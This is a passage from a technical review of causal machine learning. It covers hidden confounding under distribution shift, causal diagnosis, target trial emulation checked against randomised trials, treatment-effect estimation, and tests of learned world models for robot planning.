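Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) accept the finding in *When Shift Happens* and attribute it to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. If the task is to predict who receives food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and the chance of receiving them. When a hidden confounder changes from place to place, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome changes too. A variable that doesn't cause the outcome can then improve the prediction because it carries information about the hidden confounder.

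In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input in every setting, but a hidden variable made the trend in the pooled data slope downward. Ordinary regression and invariant risk minimization (IRM) both learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics about each setting to the regression corrected the direction, and adding a variable that reflected the hidden confounder further improved its predictions.

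The evidence from real data is less direct. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight TableShift datasets and took them as signs of hidden confounding, but a change in the outcome's mechanism could produce the same shifts. Some of their estimates are also impossible. For seven of the datasets, they estimate that the setting provides between 1.9 and 2.1 units of information about the outcome once the inputs are known, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit. Their main formula is also doubtful, because its proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only when knowing the setting doesn't change how informative the inputs are about the outcome.

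They also compared Nastl and Hardt's three sets of variables. The table gives accuracy in new settings, in per cent, averaged over five random configurations of each method.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Simple neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst setting) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
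| VREx (penalises unequal errors across settings) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strict causal set performs worst in every row. The arguably causal set is slightly ahead of the full set for three methods, by at most 1.2 percentage points. The figures are averages over untuned models, so removing doubtful variables may help a network that hasn't been carefully tuned. Boosted trees, the most accurate method in the table, do best with the full set.

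Even if Reddy's group is right about the cause, their explanation supports collecting more variables, including ones that merely reflect a hidden cause, and letting the model adapt to each setting, rather than restricting it to causal inputs.

### Two studies that favour causal methods

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive result from intensive care. Its deep network, cDEEP, predicts six outcomes, including kidney injury, sepsis and death, up to 24 hours ahead. Training alternates between improving the predictions and revising a graph of which variables influence which. The finished model uses 17 to 27 of the 39 recorded variables, depending on the outcome.

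Cheng and colleagues trained cDEEP on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on 51,617 older patients. In most comparisons it matched or beat IRM, VREx, Group DRO and dropout, a common technique for making networks less dependent on any one input. A second split, between patients admitted before and after 2014, gave similar results. The differences between patients were real, but the researchers chose where to split the data. The article describes the competing methods but not how they were tuned.

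Cheng and colleagues also trained a version called cDEEP-full on all 39 variables, and it did better than the causal version on the older patients. They acknowledge that non-causal variables may contain information the causal ones miss. That agrees with Nastl and Hardt's result, although they present cDEEP's success as a benefit of causality.

"Causal" is also a loose description of the variables cDEEP identifies. cDEEP counts a variable as a cause if changing it alters the network's prediction, and it assumes that outcomes never influence the recorded variables. Its causes of kidney injury include creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Doctors use creatinine to diagnose the injury, so it predicts the injury very well but is hardly a cause. The study shows that a network can still work with fewer inputs, which would mean fewer tests, but it is weak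 evidence that causes are more stable predictors than effects.

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph more loosely. It builds new inputs for a predictor by combining existing ones, for example by dividing one column of a table by another. It first estimates a graph and sorts the variables into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three small neural networks then choose which groups to combine and how, and they receive a larger reward when a useful new input draws on likely causes. Every variable remains available, so CAFE can depart from the graph when the data contradict it.

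Some of the tests suited the method because Malarkkan and colleagues added random disturbances to the inputs while trying to keep the mechanism behind the outcome unchanged, as the invariance theorem requires. Under the strongest disturbance, performance fell by 22 per cent for CAFE and by 59 per cent for GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance.

They also used three natural shifts in American census data. The table shows F1 scores in the old setting and then the new one. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

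| Task and shift | Original variables | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

These three shifts are better evidence for causal guidance than the artificial ones, because nobody designed the differences between California and Texas to suit an algorithm. But the final predictor in each case was a boosted-tree model with default settings. CAFE searched at length for good inputs, while the comparison model used the original variables without any tuning. Careful tuning might have closed some of the gap. Malarkkan and colleagues also give no rule for choosing these shifts from the many available. They report results for income in Ohio and employment in Texas, but not for employment in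 Ohio or income in Texas.

A separate experiment supports the causal part of the design more directly. The researchers changed only how CAFE grouped the variables. Grouping by correlation scored 2 to 6 per cent higher than random grouping, and grouping by the estimated graph scored 5 to 12 per cent higher. However, this comparison used ordinary benchmark scores, so it does not show that the graph protected CAFE in Texas.

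The limits of CAFE's advantage over GRFG match the theory. In a simulated industrial process, CAFE was 4.3 per cent ahead when the researchers hid one true cause and 1.2 per cent ahead when they hid three. The advantage disappeared when they strongly altered the mechanism that produced the outcome.

### Counterfactual diagnosis

Causal models can be used for diagnosis as well as prediction. Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri tested this use in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), while working at Babylon Health, a British company with a symptom-checking app. They argued that a diagnosis should identify the disease causing a patient's symptoms, which may not be the disease the patient is most likely to have.

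Suppose a patient with a fever has a 60 per cent chance of diabetes, which cannot cause fever in this example, and a 40 per cent chance of a chest infection. An associative ranking orders diseases by probability, so it puts diabetes first. One of the counterfactual rankings that Richens and colleagues tested orders diseases by the average number of the patient's symptoms that curing each one would remove. Curing diabetes would not remove the fever, so diabetes scores 0. If curing a chest infection would end the fever in 95 per cent of patients who have one, the infection scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and ranks first.

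The researchers compared the rankings on 1,671 vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients with a known disease. Each algorithm could list only as many diseases as the doctor it was compared with. The associative ranking included the right disease in 72.5 per cent of cases and the counterfactual ranking in 77.3 per cent, while the 44 doctors averaged 71.4 per cent. The counterfactual ranking's advantage over the associative one was larger for rare diseases.

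Both rankings used the same disease model, a network of probabilities linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms, so the experiment isolates the effect of asking a counterfactual question instead of an associative one. The gain of almost five percentage points is good evidence that this choice matters. The experiment provides no evidence about replacing deep learning, because neither ranking used a deep network, and it did not involve a change of setting. The doctors who wrote the vignettes think in terms of diseases causing symptoms, and the model has the same structure. Real patients may describe their illnesses less clearly.

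Babylon went public in the United States in 2021 and collapsed in 2023, when its American business entered bankruptcy and administrators sold its British business to eMed, another digital health company. The collapse was financial, so it is not evidence against the ranking method, but it ended the company with the most reason to try the method on patients.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies combines natural shifts chosen in advance, equal tuning and a measure of harm. Nastl and Hardt come closest, with established benchmarks and equal tuning, but they did not weight errors by harm beyond what balanced accuracy does.

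A better experiment would begin with a public list of hospitals and future dates, fixed before anyone trained a model. The list should cover events that engineers expect to cause large shifts, such as a new scanner, a new records system or a change in treatment policy. It should also cover changes in the disease itself, which favour predictors that use symptoms and test results. One team could train both deep networks and simpler models on all the variables, on the suspected causes alone, and on the suspected causes plus the effects that experts expect to remain stable. Each combination of model and variables would get the same data and tuning budget, including any time spent searching for a causal graph or building new inputs.

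The researchers would also have to agree on how much harm each type of error does before seeing the results. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, model A misses 100 cases and raises 300 false alarms, while model B misses 60 and raises 500. Model A is more accurate, at 96 per cent against 94.4, but if a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, model A's errors do 2,300 units of harm and model B's do 1,700.

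Part of that difference might come only from the models' alarm thresholds. With errors weighted this way and correct decisions counted as harmless, a model should raise an alarm whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. Evaluators should therefore use data from the old hospitals to set each model's threshold for the agreed weighting before testing it at the new ones. They should report the harm at the worst hospital as well as the average, because the invariance theorem's guarantee covers only the worst case.

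## Causal models checked against randomised trials

A well-chosen alarm threshold identifies patients who are likely to be ill. Choosing their care requires predicting what each option would achieve. Even if a model accurately predicts outcomes under current care, using it to decide how to change that care can be dangerous.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a system that learned readable rules from the data found that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often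 than other patients. The rule correctly predicted deaths under existing practice, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have fixed the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar errors they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

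Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up one curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

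The case supports Rudin's argument for readable models, since people found the error by reading a rule. It is weaker support for causal models, because the correction came from doctors' knowledge. If nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain almost no examples of how such patients fare without it, so a causal model fitted to the same records could not have estimated that outcome.

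### Accurate predictions that cause harm

The asthma rule would have become less accurate once hospitals acted on it, because asthma patients sent home would have died more often. Other harmful models stay accurate after people act on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

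In a hypothetical example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without. When the centre treated everyone, 55 per cent of patients survived and the model's AUC was 0.65. Under the new policy only 45 per cent survive, but the AUC rises to 0.75 because the patients with a poor prognosis now do worse.

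Conversely, if doctors give an effective treatment to the patients a model rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients come to harm and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason for low scores such as the one Epic's sepsis model received in Michigan.

They also prove a result about calibrated models. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients it gives a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. If a model stays calibrated after doctors start using it to assign a treatment, then its use has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. In that setting, they apply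 to any model, from a short formula to a deep network.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics have access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients of those with and without access. This directly measures the model's effect, whatever kind of model it is.

### How to estimate an effect from records

Randomised trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, so researchers often try to estimate a treatment's effect from existing records. They first describe the trial they would have run: who could enter, which treatments participants would receive, when follow-up would start and end, and which outcome would count. They then look for patients whose records fit that description. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, calls this method target trial emulation.

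Describing the trial first prevents some errors that no statistical model could correct. Suppose analysts count follow-up from diagnosis, but treatment starts three months later. Everyone in the treated group must have survived those three months, so the treatment appears to prolong life even if it does nothing. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. In both the study's emulation and the real trial, timing made little difference to deaths, while conventional analyses with errors of this kind reversed the association.

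The next step is to list the confounders, the factors that influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Stone size was a confounder in one comparison of kidney stone treatments, because surgeons tended to use open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat, and closed procedures for small ones.

| | Open surgery | Closed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 succeeded (93%) | 234 of 270 succeeded (87%) |
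| Large stones | 192 of 263 succeeded (73%) | 55 of 80 succeeded (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 succeeded (78%) | 289 of 350 succeeded (83%) |

The raw totals favour closed procedures. To adjust for stone size, analysts use the same calculation as for the invented hospital's drug, which in general form is

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₗ P(Y | A = a, L = l) × P(L = l).

Here Y is the outcome, A is the treatment and L is the set of confounders. Small stones make up 51 per cent of the 700 cases, so the adjusted success rate for open surgery is 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3 per cent. The adjusted rate for closed procedures is 77.9 per cent, so adjustment reverses the ranking.

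The formula is valid only if L includes every confounder and each type of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. The asthma records probably failed the second condition. L must also exclude anything the treatment changes, such as severity recorded a day after the invented hospital gave its drug. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) gives the example of blood pressure measured after a drug that lowers it.

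Finally, analysts test how sensitive the result is to unmeasured confounders. Suppose good general health raises the success rate of either kidney treatment by 20 percentage points. Health would then explain open surgery's entire 5.4-point advantage if the share of healthy patients were 27 percentage points higher in the open-surgery group than among other patients with stones of the same size. A surgeon can judge whether such a large imbalance is plausible, but the table cannot rule it out. With only 700 patients, chance could also explain the adjusted difference.

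Real databases have far more variables. A hundred yes-or-no characteristics define more than 10³⁰ types of patient, so analysts cannot fill in a table with a row for each. Instead, they can train a model to estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment (the propensity score) and compare treated and untreated patients whose scores are nearly equal. They can also train models to predict the outcome under each treatment and average the predictions over all patients. The choice of comparison and confounders makes the estimate causal, so any of these models can be a deep network.

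### RCT-DUPLICATE

Researchers can check this method by emulating randomised trials and comparing their results with those of the trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. The team registered each plan before comparing outcomes, and used propensity scores to balance more than 100 patient characteristics. They chose trials that insurance data could imitate well, so the results show what the method can do in favourable conditions.

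Most of the results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means that the event, such as a heart attack, happens at 80 per cent of the rate in the comparison group. The team used several measures of agreement. "Significance agreement" means that both studies support the same conclusion about whether the drug is better or no worse. "Estimate agreement" means that the database result lies inside the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval. The third measure uses the standardised difference,

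z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database),

where θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ² is its variance. The studies agree if z is between −1.96 and 1.96.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
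| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These percentages should be compared with the agreement expected between two identical trials, whose results would still differ by chance. If both trials are the same size, the second result falls inside the first one's 95 per cent confidence interval about 83 per cent of the time. The close emulations therefore did about as well on estimate agreement as repeat trials might have. However, the team separated the close emulations from the looser ones after the main analysis, and removing one or two outliers could lower the overall correlation to 0.44.

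The looser emulations failed to match some important feature of the trial. For example, insurance records do not show drugs given in hospital, and some trials made patients stop their usual medicine when they enrolled, which is rare in ordinary practice. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later analysis of 29 of the pairs, attributes much of the disagreement to these two features and to drugs whose benefit takes time to appear.

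In the published results, adjustment brought the database estimate closer to the trial's in 21 of the 29 pairs where the databases gave a single hazard ratio or similar figure. It moved the estimate further away in seven and made no difference in one. For an osteoporosis drug, the raw ratio was 1.08, which suggested slight harm, and adjustment changed it to 0.72, closer to the trial's 0.59. For a treatment for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the adjusted ratio was 1.13 but the trial's was 0.85, so a system that relied on the records would have steered patients away from a treatment that helps.

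The team tried to detect hidden confounding with control outcomes, for which they already knew the expected result. A drug that prevents blood clots should not affect hospital admissions for pneumonia, for instance, so an apparent effect suggests that the two groups of patients differed from the start. Of 35 such checks, 83 per cent gave the expected result. But the checks predicted poorly which emulations would fail. Six emulations differed from their trials by more than 1.96 standard deviations, and five of those had passed their control check.

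### Wider comparisons

Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. On average the emulations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable to the treatments, but only 59 per cent of their estimates were within 20 per cent of the trial's.

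In most of these comparisons, researchers could look up the trial's result before choosing their methods. RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials that were still running, and its predictions agreed with both on every measure. One of those trials was too small to be a demanding test, since its confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.59 to 2.79. The review also cites an older study of 16 comparisons in which the observational results were published before the trial results. The observational results markedly overstated the treatments' benefits, although the studies were not explicit trial emulations.

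Registering a plan in advance limits researchers' freedom to choose a convenient method, but few register one. *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (2026) reports that only 40 of 237 emulations had a registered protocol. Most of the 237 emulated hypothetical trials, so they had no real trial result to check against.

### Effects on individual patients

A system that recommends treatments must identify which patients will benefit, and an average effect cannot show that. Many machine-learning methods try to estimate how the effect varies with a patient's characteristics. One of the simplest trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts the second model's prediction for a given patient from the first's.

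In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such methods, two of them based on deep learning, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. Both trials assigned aspirin at random, so confounding could not distort the results. The researchers trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. In the training data, patients whom a method expected aspirin to harm did worse with aspirin, but this pattern disappeared in the test data. None of the methods gave reliable results, even on new patients from the same trial, and the more complex ones only fitted the training data more closely.

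Aspirin's effect may vary little from patient to patient, or the trials may have been too small to measure the variation. If half of all patients have a bad outcome and researchers split a test group of 6,500 in half, the treatment effects in the two halves must differ by about 7 percentage points for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Either way, the estimates were not a sound basis for deciding who should get aspirin.

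Estimates from ordinary records face confounding as well. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study*, propose a way to check them against a trial, without needing to know how the model works. Analysts divide the trial's patients into K groups and calculate

T = Σₖ (dₖ/sₖ)²,

where dₖ is the difference between the trial's effect in group k and the model's average prediction for that group, and sₖ is the standard error of the trial's estimate. If the predictions are right, T should be close to K. With five groups, a value above 11.1 would reject the model at the usual 5 per cent level. A model can still pass if its errors cancel out within each group. Cui and Yang also stress that observational data alone cannot confirm the absence of hidden confounders, which is why the method needs a trial.

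*Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) introduces a method that supplements a trial with outside data to improve its estimates of how treatment effects vary between participants. In simulations and in data from a class-size experiment, the method reduced errors and remained robust when the outside data did not match the trial.

### Which tasks need causal estimates

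A task needs causal estimates when the outcome that matters depends on the system's own recommendation. Examples include choosing a drug, dose or operation, and deciding whom to admit to hospital. A bail decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, but court records contain this information only for defendants whom judges released. A driving system planning a lane change has to predict how other drivers will respond to it. For some of these tasks, including insulin dosing, researchers can test the complete system in a randomised trial.

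Reading a scan is mainly a prediction task, because the network's answer does not change whether a tumour is present. The same is true of finding a pedestrian in a camera image or transcribing a doctor's dictation. Accuracy under realistic conditions is the right test for such tasks, and restricting the inputs to causes of the outcome has not generally made predictors more accurate in new settings.

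Many products combine the two kinds of task. A network might detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and software might then recommend a drain. A hospital can judge the detector by comparing its answers with expert diagnoses, but to judge the recommendation it needs evidence that such patients do better with a drain. Even a perfect detector can do harm if it leads doctors to treat conditions that would never have troubled the patient. A hospital could keep the network for detection and base the recommendation on a trial, or on a causal estimate that a second network helps to calculate.

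## Tests of learned world models under changed conditions

A causal estimate of a drug's effect informs a single decision, but a robot or vehicle has to choose a long series of actions and deal with the result of each one. Advocates of learned world models expect prediction to make those choices more reliable, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The theorem that capable agents contain world models does not show whether this is true, because it assumes the agents already perform well. Several experiments from 2026 tested the models themselves, mostly on simple simulated tasks.

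### How a planner uses the model

In Push-T, a standard test, a simulated disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and the system sees only images. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, ran the usual planning loop as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the current image into a list of numbers, z, and an image of the goal into another list, g.
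2. The planner draws 200 random sequences of five actions.
3. The dynamics model predicts the results of each sequence, one action at a time.
4. The planner scores every sequence, keeps the 30 best and draws 200 new ones similar to them. It goes through ten rounds of this.
5. The system carries out the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new image and starts again, up to 30 times.

The score is a weighted sum of squared distances between the predicted states and the goal,

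J = Σₖ wₖ ‖ẑ(t+k) − g‖²,

and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest J.

Each step can introduce an error. The encoder may drop a detail that matters, and the dynamics model may mispredict the effect of a push. The score does not account for collisions unless engineers add a term for them. The search may also fail to generate a safe plan, and Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety that even a perfect ranking of the candidates does not help in that case.

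Rare dangers are a particular problem for the dynamics model. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car turning left across traffic. The road will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian might step out from behind an obstruction. A model trained to predict likely futures can leave the pedestrian out, and a later risk calculation cannot reliably account for a pedestrian the model left out. They report no experiments, but their argument explains why a low average error is weak evidence of safety.

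### Compounding errors and flattering ones

Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps the total error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

If ε is 1 centimetre and L is 1.2, the error after ten steps can reach 26 centimetres. If L is 0.8, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds 5 centimetres. Tasks that involve contact tend to have a high L, because a small difference in where the disc touches the block can change which way the block turns. Replanning helps because each new image replaces a predicted state with an observed one, but it cannot undo a collision, and each new decision still depends on predictions several steps ahead.

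The search then makes the remaining errors more dangerous. If 200 candidate routes would all pass a pedestrian at a distance of 1 metre, and a model's estimates of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the largest overestimate averages about 2.75 standard deviations, or 55 centimetres. A planner that picks the route with the widest predicted gap will therefore choose one with a predicted gap of about 1.55 metres, when the true gap is 1 metre. With 50 candidates the predicted gap would be about 1.45 metres, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate. Real models also make their largest errors where they have little data, and a search over many actions can easily reach those regions.

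Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, may have observed this effect. They trained a planning system called TD-MPC2 entirely on recorded demonstrations, and it solved only 12 per cent of Push-T tasks. They suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings and that its dynamics model predicted the effects of those actions wrongly.

### Changes in colour, size and shape

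*stable-worldmodel* is a software platform for testing world models under controlled changes. LeCun is one of its creators, so the unfavourable results below come partly from an advocate of world models. Its creators tested three models on Push-T. Two, LeWM and PLDM, learn their encoders from images of the task. The third, DINO-WM, uses an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large general collection of photographs, and keeps its weights fixed. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

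| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Colour of the disc | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the disc | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Shape of the disc | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changing the background's colour cut the share of tasks that LeWM and PLDM solved from about half to 6 per cent, even though the colour does not affect how the block moves. DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the disc or block changed colour, but it was low to begin with. All three models did much better in a separate test under unchanged conditions, where they solved between 78 and 94 per cent of Push-T tasks. That test was evidently easier, so the fair comparison for each changed condition is the first row of the table.

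Maes and colleagues also examined whether large prediction errors could be used to identify plans that would fail. They ran 256 trials in each of four conditions, from familiar demonstrations to random behaviour with every visual feature altered. Prediction errors grew as the conditions became less familiar, but within each condition the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

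*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does better if it represents a scene as separate objects. Its model, SlotContrast-WM, sorts each image into "slots", ideally one per object. Like DINO-WM, SlotContrast-WM starts from a pretrained encoder with fixed weights. The paper compares it with DINO-WM and LeWM, using the same planner and the same amount of search for each model.

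When objects changed colour, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. The two robust models share the same kind of pretrained encoder, so pretraining probably explains more of the difference than the slots do. Every model failed when the shapes changed. A pretrained encoder can recognise a red block as the same kind of thing as a grey one, but a block with a new shape moves differently when the disc touches it, and the dynamics model was never trained on that motion.

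A second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, shows why success rates should be compared with those of random actions. LeWM's success rate fell to about 48 per cent when the background colour or camera angle changed. Random actions also succeed 48 per cent of the time, because success depends only on where the cube ends up.

The same study tested a training method intended to teach a network causal relationships between objects. The method hides some objects and makes the network infer them from the others. With good slots and no direct reading of the disc's position, the model solved 84.7 per cent of Push-T tasks without this training, 72 per cent when the method hid one object, and 34 per cent when it hid two. Hiding objects helped only a model with a weaker encoder that also received the disc's position, raising its success from 73.3 to 85.3 per cent. These results show that better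 perception could achieve about as much as the causal training. However, the runs took place in familiar conditions, so whether the method would help after a change remains untested.

### More accurate models that plan no better

Developers usually choose the world model with the smallest prediction error. *Learning from World Feedback* (Zhaohui Wang, July 2026) tested whether this choice makes a robot safer. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a 32-beam laser rangefinder (lidar). Wang trained four world models on the same 200 recorded runs, paired each with the same planner, and tested each on 200 runs. The reward combines progress towards the goal with a penalty for crashing, and values closer to zero are better.

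| World model | Prediction error | Average reward | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Average of three hybrids | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Hybrid: physics formula plus learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Network without the physics formula | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The network without physics had twice the prediction error of the recurrent network, but the three single models earned statistically equivalent rewards, within a margin of 1 point. Averaging three hybrids improved the predictions but made the planning much worse. In another experiment, 16 times as much training data cut the prediction error by a factor of 3.4, while the collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent.

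A planner only has to rank its candidate routes correctly. An error does no harm if the model misjudges every route by the same amount, but a much smaller error that reverses the order of two routes can cause a crash. This matters for proposals to add physics to neural networks. The physics formula in the hybrid model reduced prediction error by 20 per cent but produced no measurable gain in planning. The formula described only the robot's own motion, though, and one for the moving obstacles might have been more useful.

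Equivalent rewards do not show that the two systems are equally safe. The hybrid crashed in 36 of its 200 runs and the recurrent network in 24. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point in the hybrid's favour to 13 points against it, so the hybrid could be crashing twice as often. Wang limits the finding to settings where the system sees only part of its surroundings and a small change of path can turn a safe run into a crash. In simpler settings, where the system sees everything and motion is smooth, more accurate models tend to produce better plans.

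### Uncertainty as a warning of danger

If engineers cannot rely on a model's accuracy, they might still make the planner avoid futures for which the model's predictions are uncertain. This uncertainty is commonly measured by how much predictions from slightly different versions of the model differ. Wang added a penalty for such differences to the planner's score. Collisions ended 26 per cent of runs without the penalty and 34 per cent with the heaviest penalty. With this number of runs, chance could explain the increase, but the penalty gave no useful protection.

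The reason is that a moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so the model's uncertainty is low near something the robot might hit. Much of its uncertainty concerns open space. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative.

Other warnings worked far better with the same world model and planner. A penalty for passing close to obstacles, calculated from their observed positions, cut collisions to 1 per cent. A small network trained on records of past crashes cut them to 14 per cent. The largest safety gain in the study therefore came from a geometric rule that an engineer can write and check, rather than from a better world model. Collision rates do not show whether the robot remained useful, and Wang warns that too heavy a penalty can stop it from reaching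 its goal.

Jing and Boularias (2025) had more success with a related signal in an earlier study, *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*. They trained a second network to recognise states similar to those in the training data, and penalised plans that led to unfamiliar ones. They added this penalty to DINO-WM and tested it on simulated rope, cloth and piles of particles. The final distance from the goal fell by 27, 42 and 7 per cent respectively. Each figure averages only five scenes and uses whichever of four penalty weights worked best for that task. At one of the other weights, the planner did worse on the particles than it had with no penalty.

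These results are compatible with Wang's. A penalty on unfamiliar states helps the planner reach a goal by keeping it where its predictions are likely to be accurate, but the penalty contains no information about which familiar states are dangerous.

### Updating the model while it works

A system can also correct its world model during use. The simplest method compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. But the system then learns only about actions it has tried. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain push will fail, the planner will never choose that push, so the system will get no data to correct the mistake.

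Mete and colleagues add a second term to the training objective:

L = L_pred + αL_plan.

L_pred is the error on the system's latest observations, L_plan is the average planning score J of the candidate sequences, and α sets the balance between them. Reducing L_plan makes the model's predictions more optimistic about the candidates reaching the goal. If those predictions are right, the system succeeds; if not, the failed attempt provides an observation that corrects the model. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the tested conditions.

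| Task and change | No updating | Prediction error only | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing objects with new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Reaching with an arm, degraded images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Moving between two rooms, degraded images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Across eight groups of changed conditions, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for updating on prediction error alone. New shapes had reduced performance even with a pretrained encoder, and the full method recovered part of that loss. However, it slightly reduced performance on the two-room task, for reasons the researchers do not yet understand.

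The gain depends on being able to fail safely. If an optimistic push of a simulated disc misses, the system can try again up to 30 times, but a patient may not survive an insulin dose chosen with the same optimism. When Mete and colleagues reversed the added term to make the model pessimistic, it succeeded less often than with ordinary updating, so a more cautious version of the method would probably lose its benefit. Constant updating also makes an assessor's tests outdated, although they limited the drift by restoring the original weights after each task.

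### Go and the limits of a perfect model

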